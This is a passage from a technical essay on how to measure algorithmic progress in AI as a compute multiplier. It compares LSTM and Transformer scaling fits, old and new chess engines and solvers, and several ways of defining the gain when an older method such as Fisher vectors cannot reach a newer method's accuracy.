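A straight line has no ceiling, so this method turns any difference in capability into a finite compute multiplier. On the common scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula implies that GPT-4's recipe would match GPT-5 with e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520, times as much compute. With the slope from the LLaMA 2 family (0.20), it would take about 190 times as much, and with the slope from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12), about 6,300 times. The formula cannot represent a limit on the capability GPT-4's recipe could reach. Putting Fisher vectors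 and AlexNet on one scale would not solve the 2012 problem either, because converting the difference to compute would still require a slope for Fisher vectors well beyond the sizes anyone trained.

Ho and colleagues were open about the assumption of a fixed slope. If new algorithms change k, the annual saving could be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, and they wrote that they had too little data to test this. What they could do was look for the gains directly, as a rough check on the overall pace. They grouped models of similar capability and measured how fast the compute needed for each level had fallen. The results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. They also grouped models of similar compute and measured how fast capability had risen:

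| Training compute (FLOP) | Annual rise in capability |
|---|---|
| about 10^23 | 1.6 |
| about 10^24 | 0.3 |
| about 10^25 | 0.8 |
| about 4 × 10^26 | 1.2 |

If progress only shifts the line upward, the second column should be the same at every scale, apart from noise. The values clearly vary, but they don't rise or fall steadily, and each comes from only three to seven models. Such scattered values fit a constant slope about as well as a changing one. The slopes of the three LLaMA families don't show which is right, because the newest family has the lowest slope and Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that estimate.

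*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the scale-independent model, based on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which argues that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured gains. To illustrate the opposite extreme, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² unless compute grows. Under this formula, an efficiency gain measured on today's largest models could be entirely absent at the scale of the systems they replaced.

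## Experiments in which the older method could be scaled up

Most of the evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale comes from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The researchers trained an older type of language model, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), at many sizes and fitted a scaling curve to the results. Nobody has done this with Fisher vectors. An LSTM processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size, whereas the newer Transformer can access every earlier token in the passage directly.

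Many old chess engines and old solvers for logic and optimization problems can also be scaled up, because they still run on computers much faster than those of their time.

### LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes

The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Both were trained on the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more data. For each design, the researchers tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula for the best rate at any size. A badly tuned LSTM would have made the Transformer's gain look too large.

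They also checked whether a different LSTM would do better. A two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one and had a smaller scaling exponent. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, was standard for LSTMs, but removing it lowered one small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The final comparison therefore used a single layer without dropout.

The researchers subtracted a shared floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted

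$$L(C) - 1.9 = A \cdot C^{-a}$$

to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upward.

| Design | Exponent a | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer without four later improvements | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the four improvements made after 2017 save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is much smaller. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The extrapolated gain at 2017 compute levels is about 77.

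Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, proposed that the change from LSTMs to Transformers saved more compute at larger scales, and estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites work on speech models in which Transformers also had the steeper scaling curve, but several other comparisons of network designs found little difference in scaling exponents.

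### The gain as a function of compute

The table of fits is enough to derive the CEG function. If an LSTM trained with compute C_L and a modern Transformer trained with C_T reach the same loss, then

$$39.7 \cdot C_L^{-0.067} = 86.2 \cdot C_T^{-0.093}$$

Solving for the Transformer's compute gives

$$C_T = \left(\frac{86.2}{39.7}\right)^{1/0.093} C_L^{\,0.067/0.093} \approx 4{,}170 \cdot C_L^{\,0.72}$$

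and the gain is

$$f(C_L) = \frac{C_L}{C_T} \approx \frac{C_L^{\,0.28}}{4{,}170}$$

The backward multiplier, which is the gain calculated from an LSTM's result, nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. By the same equation, the forward multiplier grows in proportion to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.39.

| Compute of the starting model (FLOP) | Backward, starting from an LSTM | Forward, starting from a Transformer |
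|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^17 | 14 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 49 | 220 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,200 |

These values are approximate. The rounded coefficients give gains of 6.8 and 25 at the two losses for which the researchers reported 7.9 and 29.

At 10^22 FLOP, the multipliers in the two directions differ by almost a factor of ten, although both come from the same pair of curves. The forward multiplier is larger because it is measured at a lower loss, which only a much larger LSTM can reach. It is still finite at every scale because the fit gives the LSTM no separate accuracy ceiling. The curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, far below any run in the fit, and the LSTM would be more efficient below that point.

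### From small experiments to 2023

Training the largest LSTM took roughly 10^17 FLOP, by the usual approximation of six times the parameters times the tokens. The LSTM fit therefore covers about a factor of ten in compute. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the lower of the two measured losses, so even the 29-fold gain seems to depend partly on extrapolating beyond the trained models.

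The estimate for 2023 is for a much larger amount of compute, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a factor of 352 to the change from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else it counted. Multiplied together, these give the total of 3,360 mentioned earlier, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

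The earlier range of 485 to 35,860 came from changing the gap between the exponents by 25% while keeping the curve at its measured height at 10^16 FLOP. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, the same change gives totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range still spans a factor of 74, but it is fairer because the wider one also changes the predicted losses of models that the researchers trained.

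The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, well below 0.0065, which is 25% of the gap. The researchers were more worried about tuning, because the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well and they found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap or change the exponent.

The fit is also only weak evidence that the LSTM's loss does not level off above the floor of 1.9. By the fitted curve, the largest LSTM still had a loss of about 4.8, and it is hard to tell where a curve will level off while it is still falling steeply. The researchers' separate fits put every design's floor close to 1.9, which is mild evidence against a higher floor for the LSTM. But those fits allowed only floors between 1.3 and 2.2, so they could not have produced a floor of 3.

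An older result gives a reason to suspect that LSTMs have some kind of limit. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) compared how well LSTMs and Transformers predict tokens at different positions in a passage. LSTMs matched Transformers near the beginning but stopped improving within about the first 100 tokens, while Transformers kept improving with more context. This is a plateau in context length rather than in training compute, and a larger memory might postpone it. The later experiments barely tested this weakness because their passages were only 128 tokens long. The Transformer's advantage could well be larger on longer passages.

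Extrapolating the gain itself can also fail. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, and later work, known as Chinchilla scaling, recommended increasing model size and data about equally. Under the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, this rebalancing improves efficiency by a factor of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10^19 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. Somebody who had measured the gain only up to 10^19 FLOP would have concluded that the advantage was disappearing.

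### The same models at 63% a year and at zero

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen as the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of modern Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The models all use the same algorithm, but compute rises 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models.

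These models become about 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but they have a constant gain of 2, with no annual improvement, over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token. The reported 63% comes entirely from moving along two curves with different slopes. The exponents derived above imply 48% a year in the backward direction and 73% in the forward direction.

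A reference method with an accuracy ceiling would make this worse. Even without new ideas, the measured annual progress of newer models would accelerate without limit as they approached the ceiling, and no rate could be calculated once they passed it. A long-run rate of progress that starts from a pre-AlexNet method would have this problem if Fisher vectors level off.

### Old chess engines with more time

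Chess engines are easy to scale because they play better when they search for longer. Longer searches increase the compute used during a game, not during training.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment comparing an old chess engine with a new one at both old and new hardware levels. In his hypothetical result, the new engine beats the old one with 1% of the old hardware, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. The two figures could differ because programmers adapt each engine to the computers of its day. The 10,000-fold figure would then reflect both better software and software suited to bigger machines. He also warned that giving the old engine enough compute to win might be prohibitively expensive.

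Hippke (2021) made a forward comparison over a shorter period in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, kept improving with more compute and matched Stockfish 13, from 2021, when given about 32 times as much, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed without testing that the result would hold for longer ones.

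An attempt to measure a multiplier for Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, failed because it lost all 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish. From published ratings, Hippke expected Rebel to draw about one game in 2,200, so collecting ten draws would have taken around 15 days of computing. The result doesn't mean that Rebel had reached a ceiling, because a test in which the older method scores zero can't show whether it is improving.

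More search brings smaller and smaller benefits. One contributor to the discussion of Christiano's proposal put the gain from doubling compute at about 300 Elo points for a very small search, falling to about 30 after ten doublings. If the gain kept shrinking in the same proportion, all further doublings together would add about 115 points. No amount of compute would then let the older engine match one more than 115 points stronger, and the multiplier would be infinite. If the gain shrank more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/n at the nth doubling, the total would have no limit in this calculation. Ten doublings are too few to show which pattern holds.

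The chess data don't establish that the multiplier is finite, but the rules of chess imply that it is for any old engine capable of exhaustive search. As in Go, such a search would eventually find perfect play.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) reports that a modern version of Stockfish on a 1994 personal computer plays at about the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. Because this comparison tests the newer program on older hardware, it does not show whether Deep Blue's program could ever have matched Stockfish on modern hardware.

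The closest parallel to AlexNet comes from Go. Another contributor to the same discussion wrote that KataGo, a neural-network engine, reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while examining almost no future moves, and that older engines can't reach this rank even on large clusters. If so, the older method plateaued below the level the newer one reaches. But the contributor gave no measurements and left out the large amount of compute used to train KataGo's network.

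### SAT solvers on a computer 20 years newer

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Solvers had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
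|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege_v3 (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The three old solvers gained very different amounts from the same increase in speed. Siege_v3 solved two and a half times as many problems on the new computer as on the old one, while Grasp solved only three more. Grasp was the best of the three by a wide margin on the old computer, and siege_v3 was the best on the new one. Anyone who chose the best program in 1999 to represent the older generation would therefore have chosen the one that gained least from faster hardware.

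Fichte and colleagues also tested a basic solver that Donald Knuth wrote to represent the approach of the early 1990s. It solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so it appeared to have plateaued. With a preprocessor that simplifies the formula first, the same solver went from 4 to 45. Changing one stage of the program removed the apparent plateau, much as power normalization did for Fisher vectors with more patches.

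Grasp could in principle get past its plateau, since a systematic search will eventually settle any formula if it has enough time and memory. But the time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a computer many times faster may solve only a few more problems within 900 seconds. Memory per problem was also the same on both machines, and a solver short of memory gains less from speed.

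With the best old solver chosen for each problem, the old generation solved 87 problems on the old computer and 124 on the new one. The new generation solved 124 on the old computer, so at that level two decades of better algorithms were worth about as much as two decades of better hardware. On the new computer, the new generation solved 198. The old generation never reached that level, so the experiment gives no multiplier for it.

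### Integer programming and the time cap

Integer programming finds the best solution to a planning problem in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Hernandez and Brown used a 21-year benchmark of integer programming software as a comparison. It came from Robert Bixby, who was the chief executive of a company that sells such software and had an incentive to show large gains. The measured speed doubled every 13 months, a gain of roughly 700,000-fold over the 21 years.

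By contrast, the benchmark's cap of 30,000 seconds per problem lowers the measured gain. Suppose a new solver needs 10 seconds for a problem and the old one would need 3 million seconds, or about five weeks. The true gain is 300,000, but the measured gain is only 3,000, and it would be the same if the old solver never finished.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of cap matters. They ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and took the fastest solver of each generation for each problem. The new solvers were about 50 times faster on problems that both generations solved within 24 hours. But the old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 problems in the most recent benchmark set within that time, and the new ones typically solved those 149 in 104 seconds.

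Including the failures can give almost any answer, depending on the time assigned to each one. Some benchmarks penalize a failure by counting it as ten or a hundred times the time limit.

| Time limit | Failure counted as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The first column counts each failure as the least time the old solver could have needed, a minimum that rises with the time limit. The penalties in the other columns are arbitrary, so those figures could be too high or too low. Koch and colleagues preferred to report the 50-fold speed-up on problems that both generations can solve alongside the share of problems that only the new one can solve.

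For linear programming, the easier problem without the whole-number requirement, the old solvers kept improving with more time. They solved 56 of 60 test problems within a day and eventually all of them, provided they had enough memory. The average gain for linear programming was only about nine. For integer programming, extending the time from two hours to 24 let the old solvers solve only 14 more problems, and 149 remained unsolved.

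The gain was larger on harder problems, as it was for LSTMs at lower losses. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bixby and others in which the average speed-up between 1997 and 2002 was about 12-fold overall, but 528-fold on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Selecting problems on which the old solver did badly exaggerates the difference, because the solver was just unlucky on some of them. Luck probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

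The speedup multiplier for one very large linear program was at first infinite and later became finite. When researchers published the problem in 2008, no existing program could solve it, partly because the suitable method needed at least 256 gigabytes of memory. In 2009 somebody solved it in 139 days by keeping part of the data outside main memory. Koch and colleagues call this "infinite progress in the first year". A later program on a larger machine took 16.5 hours, which was about 200 times faster. The original failure came from limits on memory and on how long people would wait, which a workaround and later hardware removed.

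### What carries over to Fisher vectors

The solvers and chess engines show that small gains over a range of computation are poor evidence that a method has reached its limit. Grasp and the old integer-programming solvers hardly benefited from much more computation, even though both use methods that would eventually finish. The same caution applies to the contest results of 2011 and 2012.

But the guarantee that makes those multipliers finite doesn't apply to image recognition, because more computation doesn't add new labels or restore details missing from the features.

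LSTMs are a closer comparison because they also learn from data and have no guarantee of success. They show that an older learning method can fall behind just because its scaling exponent is smaller. The effect is mild over a small range of compute. Suppose Fisher vectors and AlexNet's method were equally efficient at Sánchez and Perronnin's accuracy, and their exponents had the same ratio as those of LSTMs and Transformers. If AlexNet used 5 to 50 times as much compute as Sánchez and Perronnin's system, the forward multiplier at AlexNet's accuracy would be only about 2 to 5. A multiplier in the millions would require a much larger difference in exponents, or a ceiling on the accuracy Fisher vectors can reach.

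However, there is no reason to expect that ratio to hold for image features. LSTMs also had two advantages that Fisher vectors lacked in 2012: training adjusted every layer of the LSTM, and larger models were trained on more text.

The direct experiment would train one well-tuned Fisher-vector recipe at many sizes, using more labelled images at larger sizes. Enlarging Sánchez and Perronnin's system a thousandfold would take about 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP. At peak single-precision speed, the eight graphics processors that ran the final LSTM and Transformer experiments could have performed about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in the three days they ran. Memory would be a harder problem than compute, because if the whole increase went into longer vectors, each image would be represented by about a billion numbers, and the classifiers for 1,000 categories would need a trillion weights, or about 4 terabytes.

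## Ways to define the multiplier when the older method cannot reach the target

Even a Fisher-vector run a thousand times larger than any so far might fall short of AlexNet's accuracy. There are at least eight ways to define the compute-equivalent gain in that case, and for the same two methods they can give values from a single-digit number to infinity.

### What has to be held fixed

Before choosing a definition, researchers have to decide what they may change when scaling up the older method. Under Hernandez and Brown's rule, they give it more compute, the parameters that go with it, some tuning, and any extra data it needs to avoid overfitting. So if ImageNet's 1.28 million training images limit a Fisher-vector system, they would label more images rather than conclude that its accuracy cannot improve further.

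This choice can decide whether a multiplier exists. In the invented pair of curves, the newer method's error is 0.05 + 0.10·C^(−0.2) and the older method's is 0.20 + 0.06·C^(−0.2), with C measured in AlexNet training runs. The newer method reaches 15% error at C = 1, while the older one never does. But if more labelled images lowered the older method's floor from 0.20 to 0.14, it would reach 15% at C = 6^5 = 7,776. That figure would not include the cost of the labels.

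The multiplier depends just as much on what else is held fixed. Andrej Karpathy put the training cost of nanochat, a small language model, at $73. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, it matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for software that uses the hardware better. The multiplier is then 600 if all four count, 100 if hardware prices are held constant, and 5 if only the learning algorithm may change.

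Yearly rates differ in the same way. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of around 10-fold, which includes better data and later stages of training. The two estimates also use different methods, so what they hold fixed probably explains only part of the gap.

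Tuning is harder to hold fixed because nobody knows how good the best settings would be. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, an older way of adjusting a network's weights, was inherently worse for Transformers than a newer one called Adam. With settings from recent work, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a gap of only 1.67 times. But those settings included a small batch (the number of examples processed before each adjustment), and the paper reports that scaling up stochastic gradient descent was nearly impossible with batches over 128. Somebody who tried only large batches could easily have reported that it cannot reach Adam's accuracy. Giving both methods the same tuning effort is a reasonable standard, but it still favours the newer one if the field has already found good settings for it.

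The remaining question is how much ingenuity to allow when scaling up the older method. Hernandez and Brown's rule allows nothing cleverer than the items on their list, which would exclude Simonyan and colleagues' second Fisher layer. They set aside an alternative that might allow it, which was to consider what an elite 2012 team could have done. To observe something similar, they suggested having talented physicists and mathematicians who didn't know modern machine learning work on the problem without access to modern results, but they thought this would be very expensive. If the team reinvented convolutional networks, the multiplier would compare AlexNet's method with itself.

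The strict rule is better for a compute multiplier because other researchers can at least repeat the experiment. They might still disagree about whether a change is tuning or a new idea. One such change, taking the square root of each entry in a Fisher vector, takes about one line of code and removed an apparent plateau on PASCAL VOC.

### Eight answers for one pair of curves

Suppose the older method's largest run used ten times AlexNet's compute (C = 10) and ended at 23.8% error, while the newer method reaches the target of 15% error at C = 1.

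| Definition | Answer for the invented curves | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Call it undefined and publish both curves | No number | The flattening is a real ceiling |
| Lower bound from the largest run | More than 10 | Less compute would not have done better |
| Extrapolate the older curve | 190,000 to infinity | The fitted formula holds far beyond the data |
| Measure inside the overlap range | 8 at 30% error, 41 at 26% | An easier target is the one of interest |
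| Backward multiplier | 41 from C = 1, 234 from C = 10 | The older result is worth matching |
| Chain through a middle method | 76 to 11,600 | Gains at different targets can be multiplied |
| Accuracy gained at fixed compute | 11 points at C = 1 | Every point counts the same |
| Common capability scale | 0.69 units at C = 1 | One number describes capability |

### No number, or a lower bound

When a ratio would be astronomical, Hernandez and Brown recommend analysing a graph of the scaling curve, because it shows the whole relationship between training compute and accuracy. In their own graph, GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of compute, so no choice of target could reverse that ranking. VGG-11 was less efficient than AlexNet at reaching 79.1% but went on to a higher accuracy, which a single ratio at 79.1% would not show.

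For the invented pair, the graph would show the newer method ahead throughout and the older one levelling off towards 20% error. But a published curve ends where the runs end, so it can show only a plateau. Calling the multiplier undefined is a stronger claim, because it also covers runs that nobody has tried.

We can tell without a curve that the multiplier is undefined if the older method cannot do the task at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists changes that researchers can't really quantify as efficiency, including the ability to process images as well as text. A model that accepts only text cannot describe a photograph at any scale. Fisher vectors are a harder case because they do the same task as AlexNet, but less accurately.

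A lower bound needs fewer assumptions. The older method missed the target at C = 10 and the newer method reaches it at C = 1, so the gain is more than 10. However, the bound mostly reflects how much compute was available for the older method. If the older method had been run only up to C = 1, the bound would have been 1, even with both methods unchanged.

The published Fisher-vector runs give a nearly useless lower bound. Sánchez and Perronnin used an estimated 0.02 to 0.2 times AlexNet's compute, so their result shows only that the gain at AlexNet's accuracy is more than 0.02, or at best more than 0.2. Because both figures are below 1, the result doesn't establish that AlexNet was the more efficient method. Davidson and colleagues' bound of 20 for Toolformer was more informative because GPT-3 happened to be very large.

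One further assumption can strengthen the bound. At 23.8% error the invented gain is 234. If gains never shrink as the target gets harder, the gain at 15% must be at least 234, not merely more than 10. LSTMs and Transformers fit this pattern, but the change from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling doesn't, since its estimated gain fell from 2.6 to about 1 before rising again. (The time cap in the solver benchmarks also produces a lower bound.)

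### Extrapolating the older curve

Extrapolation estimates the compute the older method would need to reach the target, which is the number most people want. Suppose researchers know that the older method's error is 29.5% at C = 0.1 and 23.8% at C = 10. They can draw a power law through both points for any error floor they assume.

| Assumed floor | Predicted error at C = 1 | Compute needed to reach 15% |
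|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5% | 190,000 |
| 5% | 26.5% | 550,000 |
| 14% | 26.3% | 80 billion |
| 20% (the true floor) | 26.0% | never |

A third run at C = 1 would hardly help, because the predictions differ by only half a percentage point. A range that includes only the statistical error of one fitted formula is therefore much too narrow, and it should also cover different floors.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* varied the floor in its fits from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that this affected the total gain much less than the exponents did. This is reassuring if all designs share one floor, but it doesn't test the case in which only the older method has a high floor.

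When the range includes infinity, even a 1% chance that the older method never reaches the target makes the average multiplier infinite. Researchers can instead report the median along with that probability. For Fisher vectors, the probability would be largely a matter of judgement, but reporting it lets readers see it and disagree.

### Comparing the methods where both have results

The overlap range contains the performance levels that both methods can reach. For the invented pair, this is every error above 20%, although the runs cover only errors of 23.8% and up. Where the runs cover the error level, the gain can be calculated without extrapolation, and it is 8 at 30% error and 41 at 26%.

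Researchers still have to choose the target level. For its tests of individual components, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used the lowest loss that every variant reached, which was 5.3. This rule is sensible, but it makes the target depend on the weakest variant. At that loss, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was only 7.9, far below the extrapolated gain at 2023 compute levels. As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, easy targets make better algorithms look less important because older models soon reach those targets with extra compute.

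The backward multiplier uses the older method's result as the level to match, so it is finite as long as the newer method can reach that level. For the hypothetical older method at C = 1, the multiplier is 41.

In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho points out that discussions often conflate the two directions. He thought there was little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ. The later LSTM and Transformer fits suggest that they differ by almost a factor of ten at 10^22 FLOP.

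The two directions can give different multipliers only because they measure the gain at different levels of accuracy. If the gain is the same at every level, both directions give the same multiplier. If the older method's accuracy has a ceiling between the two levels, only the backward multiplier can be calculated.

A backward multiplier can mislead even when it is finite. If the older method's run grows from C = 10 to C = 100, its error falls by only 1.4 points, but the multiplier rises from 234 to about 1,600. Most of the additional compute barely improves the older method, yet all of it counts towards the newer method's gain. Using more compute on the older method near its ceiling can therefore make the multiplier arbitrarily large.

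Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, makes a related distinction between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached, so researchers can measure it directly. Frontier progress depends on what would have happened if somebody in, say, 2012 had massively scaled up the methods of that time. Scher notes that if anyone had done so, we would now be measuring catch-up progress.

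Even the catch-up multiplier depends on the capability level chosen. Scher calculated yearly gains for language models from 2023 to 2025 and found that they ranged from about 2-fold at one capability level to 30,000-fold at another, with a median of 16-fold. The most extreme values come from very few models, so they probably reflect noise more than algorithmic progress.

Catch-up can also be faster than frontier progress because later developers learn from earlier models. In distillation, developers train a small model on a large model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation therefore raises the backward multiplier without letting anyone reach a new level of capability with the same amount of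 compute.

AlexNet didn't learn from Fisher vectors in this way, so a backward comparison would be fairly clean. Researchers could train small versions of AlexNet until one matched Sánchez and Perronnin's 74.3% accuracy on the 2010 images, then compare the compute used by the two methods. This would take far less hardware than scaling up Fisher vectors, but it wouldn't show how Fisher vectors behave above 74.3%.

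### Chains through intermediate methods

A middle method might be comparable with the older method at an easy target and with the newer one at a hard target. It is tempting to multiply the two gains. When both comparisons use the same target, this works perfectly, because the middle method's compute cancels:

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{mid}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

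The record holders in Hernandez and Brown's series form a chain of this kind at 79.1% accuracy, so leaving out MobileNet would not change the total of 44.

But if the older method can't reach the final target, the comparisons have to use different targets, so the middle method's compute no longer cancels. Suppose a middle method has an error of 0.12 + 0.10·C^(−0.2), or 22% at C = 1. It can reach every target in this table.

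| Target for older and middle | Gain | Target for middle and newer | Gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5.4 | 22% | 14 | 76 |
| 26% | 5.4 | 15% | 412 | 2,200 |
| 23.8% | 23 | 15% | 412 | 9,400 |

Each individual gain is correct, but the products differ by a factor of more than 100. All the products are finite, even though the older method never reaches 15%.

The multiplier also depends on the choice of middle method. A method with an error of 0.13 + 0.09·C^(−0.2) would also have 22% error at C = 1, but using it with the targets in the middle row gives a multiplier of 11,600 instead of 2,200.

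Changing one factor can also shift the total substantially in real chains. The total gain of 3,360 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* includes a factor of 2, taken from the literature, for mixture-of-experts designs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites other work that estimated this gain as 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Replacing the 2 with 7 would raise the total to about 11,800.

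Multiplying gains can give the wrong total even at a single target if the gains weren't measured between successive complete methods. At a loss of 5.3, multiplying the gains measured for individual components by the gain from replacing the LSTM gave 21.7, but the modern Transformer's measured gain over the LSTM was 7.9. For the four improvements made after 2017, the product was 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33.

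The researchers had measured each component by removing it from the finished Transformer, whose other parts may have depended on it. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Some of the discrepancy may be measurement error, though. When they used individual training curves instead of the fitted scaling curves, the gain from the four improvements was 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

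### Measuring accuracy instead of compute

Researchers can also fix the compute and report how much accuracy the newer method adds. In the invented example, the gain is 11 percentage points at C = 1, about 5 at C = 0.01 and 13 at C = 100, and it never exceeds 15, the difference between the floors. Researchers can measure this gain without extrapolation at any compute budget where both methods have been run.

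Gains measured in points of accuracy are hard to interpret. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of 5 points, but only the first removes nearly all the remaining errors. Researchers also cannot multiply points of accuracy by the gain from cheaper hardware, as they can with a compute multiplier.

In Epoch AI's example of a comparison at fixed compute, the small language model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored substantially higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. To convert the higher score into a compute gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, Epoch AI had to use the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models. The scores were measured, but the multiplier depends on whether GPT-3's recipe would have followed that relationship with more compute.

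For AlexNet, the closest comparison of this kind is with the Fisher network, which scored 2.5 points lower and probably needed roughly similar compute. No comparable result exists for ordinary Fisher vectors, because the best documented system used much less compute than AlexNet.

A common capability scale, like the one Ho and colleagues fitted through models that shared tests, makes accuracy gains easier to compare. On a single test with the scale's default settings, capability is the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error. The step from 89% to 94% is 0.66 units and the step from 94.99% to 99.99% is 6.3, which agrees much better with Hernandez and Brown's intuition. In the invented example, the older method scores 1.05 at C = 1 and the newer one scores 1.73. The difference between the unrounded scores is 0.69.

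Ho and colleagues' scale implies that better algorithms and data raise the capability of real language models by about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.5. By their fit to the length of task a model can complete, a gain of 0.3 units roughly triples that length. The scale can therefore express progress as longer tasks, which people care about, without a compute multiplier. It relies on the assumption that one number describes capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. For example, Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding test and lower on one that used images.

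Converting the difference back into compute once again requires a straight line with no ceiling. The multiplier is about 49,000 if the line has the older invented curve's slope between C = 0.1 and C = 10, and about 80 if it has the newer curve's slope over the same range. But the older method can't get above 1.39 units, its value at 20% error, so multiplying its compute by either number would not bring it to the newer method's accuracy.

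### An analogy from price statistics

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the part of an increase in capability that compute doesn't explain, just as economists estimate productivity growth as the part of output growth that labour and capital don't explain. A closer analogy to the missing multiplier is a price index in the year a new product appears, when there is no price from the previous year to compare with.

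In 1940 John Hicks proposed using the reservation price, which is the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product. Jerry Hausman applied this to a new breakfast cereal by estimating how its sales responded to price and extending the demand curve to zero sales. This closely resembles extrapolating the older method's scaling curve, and it is similarly sensitive to the curve's shape outside the data.

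Robert Feenstra's method can give a new product a finite benefit even if its reservation price is infinite. It assumes a constant elasticity of substitution between products and adjusts the price index based on the share of spending that goes to new ones. If new products take 10% of spending and the elasticity is 3, the index falls by about 5%.

The analogy that treats compute as the price of an accuracy level first available in 2012 fails because a reservation price describes what buyers would pay, whereas the forward multiplier describes what a method can do. Even if every laboratory in 2011 would have paid for at most a thousand times AlexNet's compute, we still wouldn't know whether Fisher vectors could have reached 79.1%. Feenstra's approach would also need data on how users trade off different levels of accuracy, and it would measure economic benefit, not compute.

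### Matching the definition to the purpose

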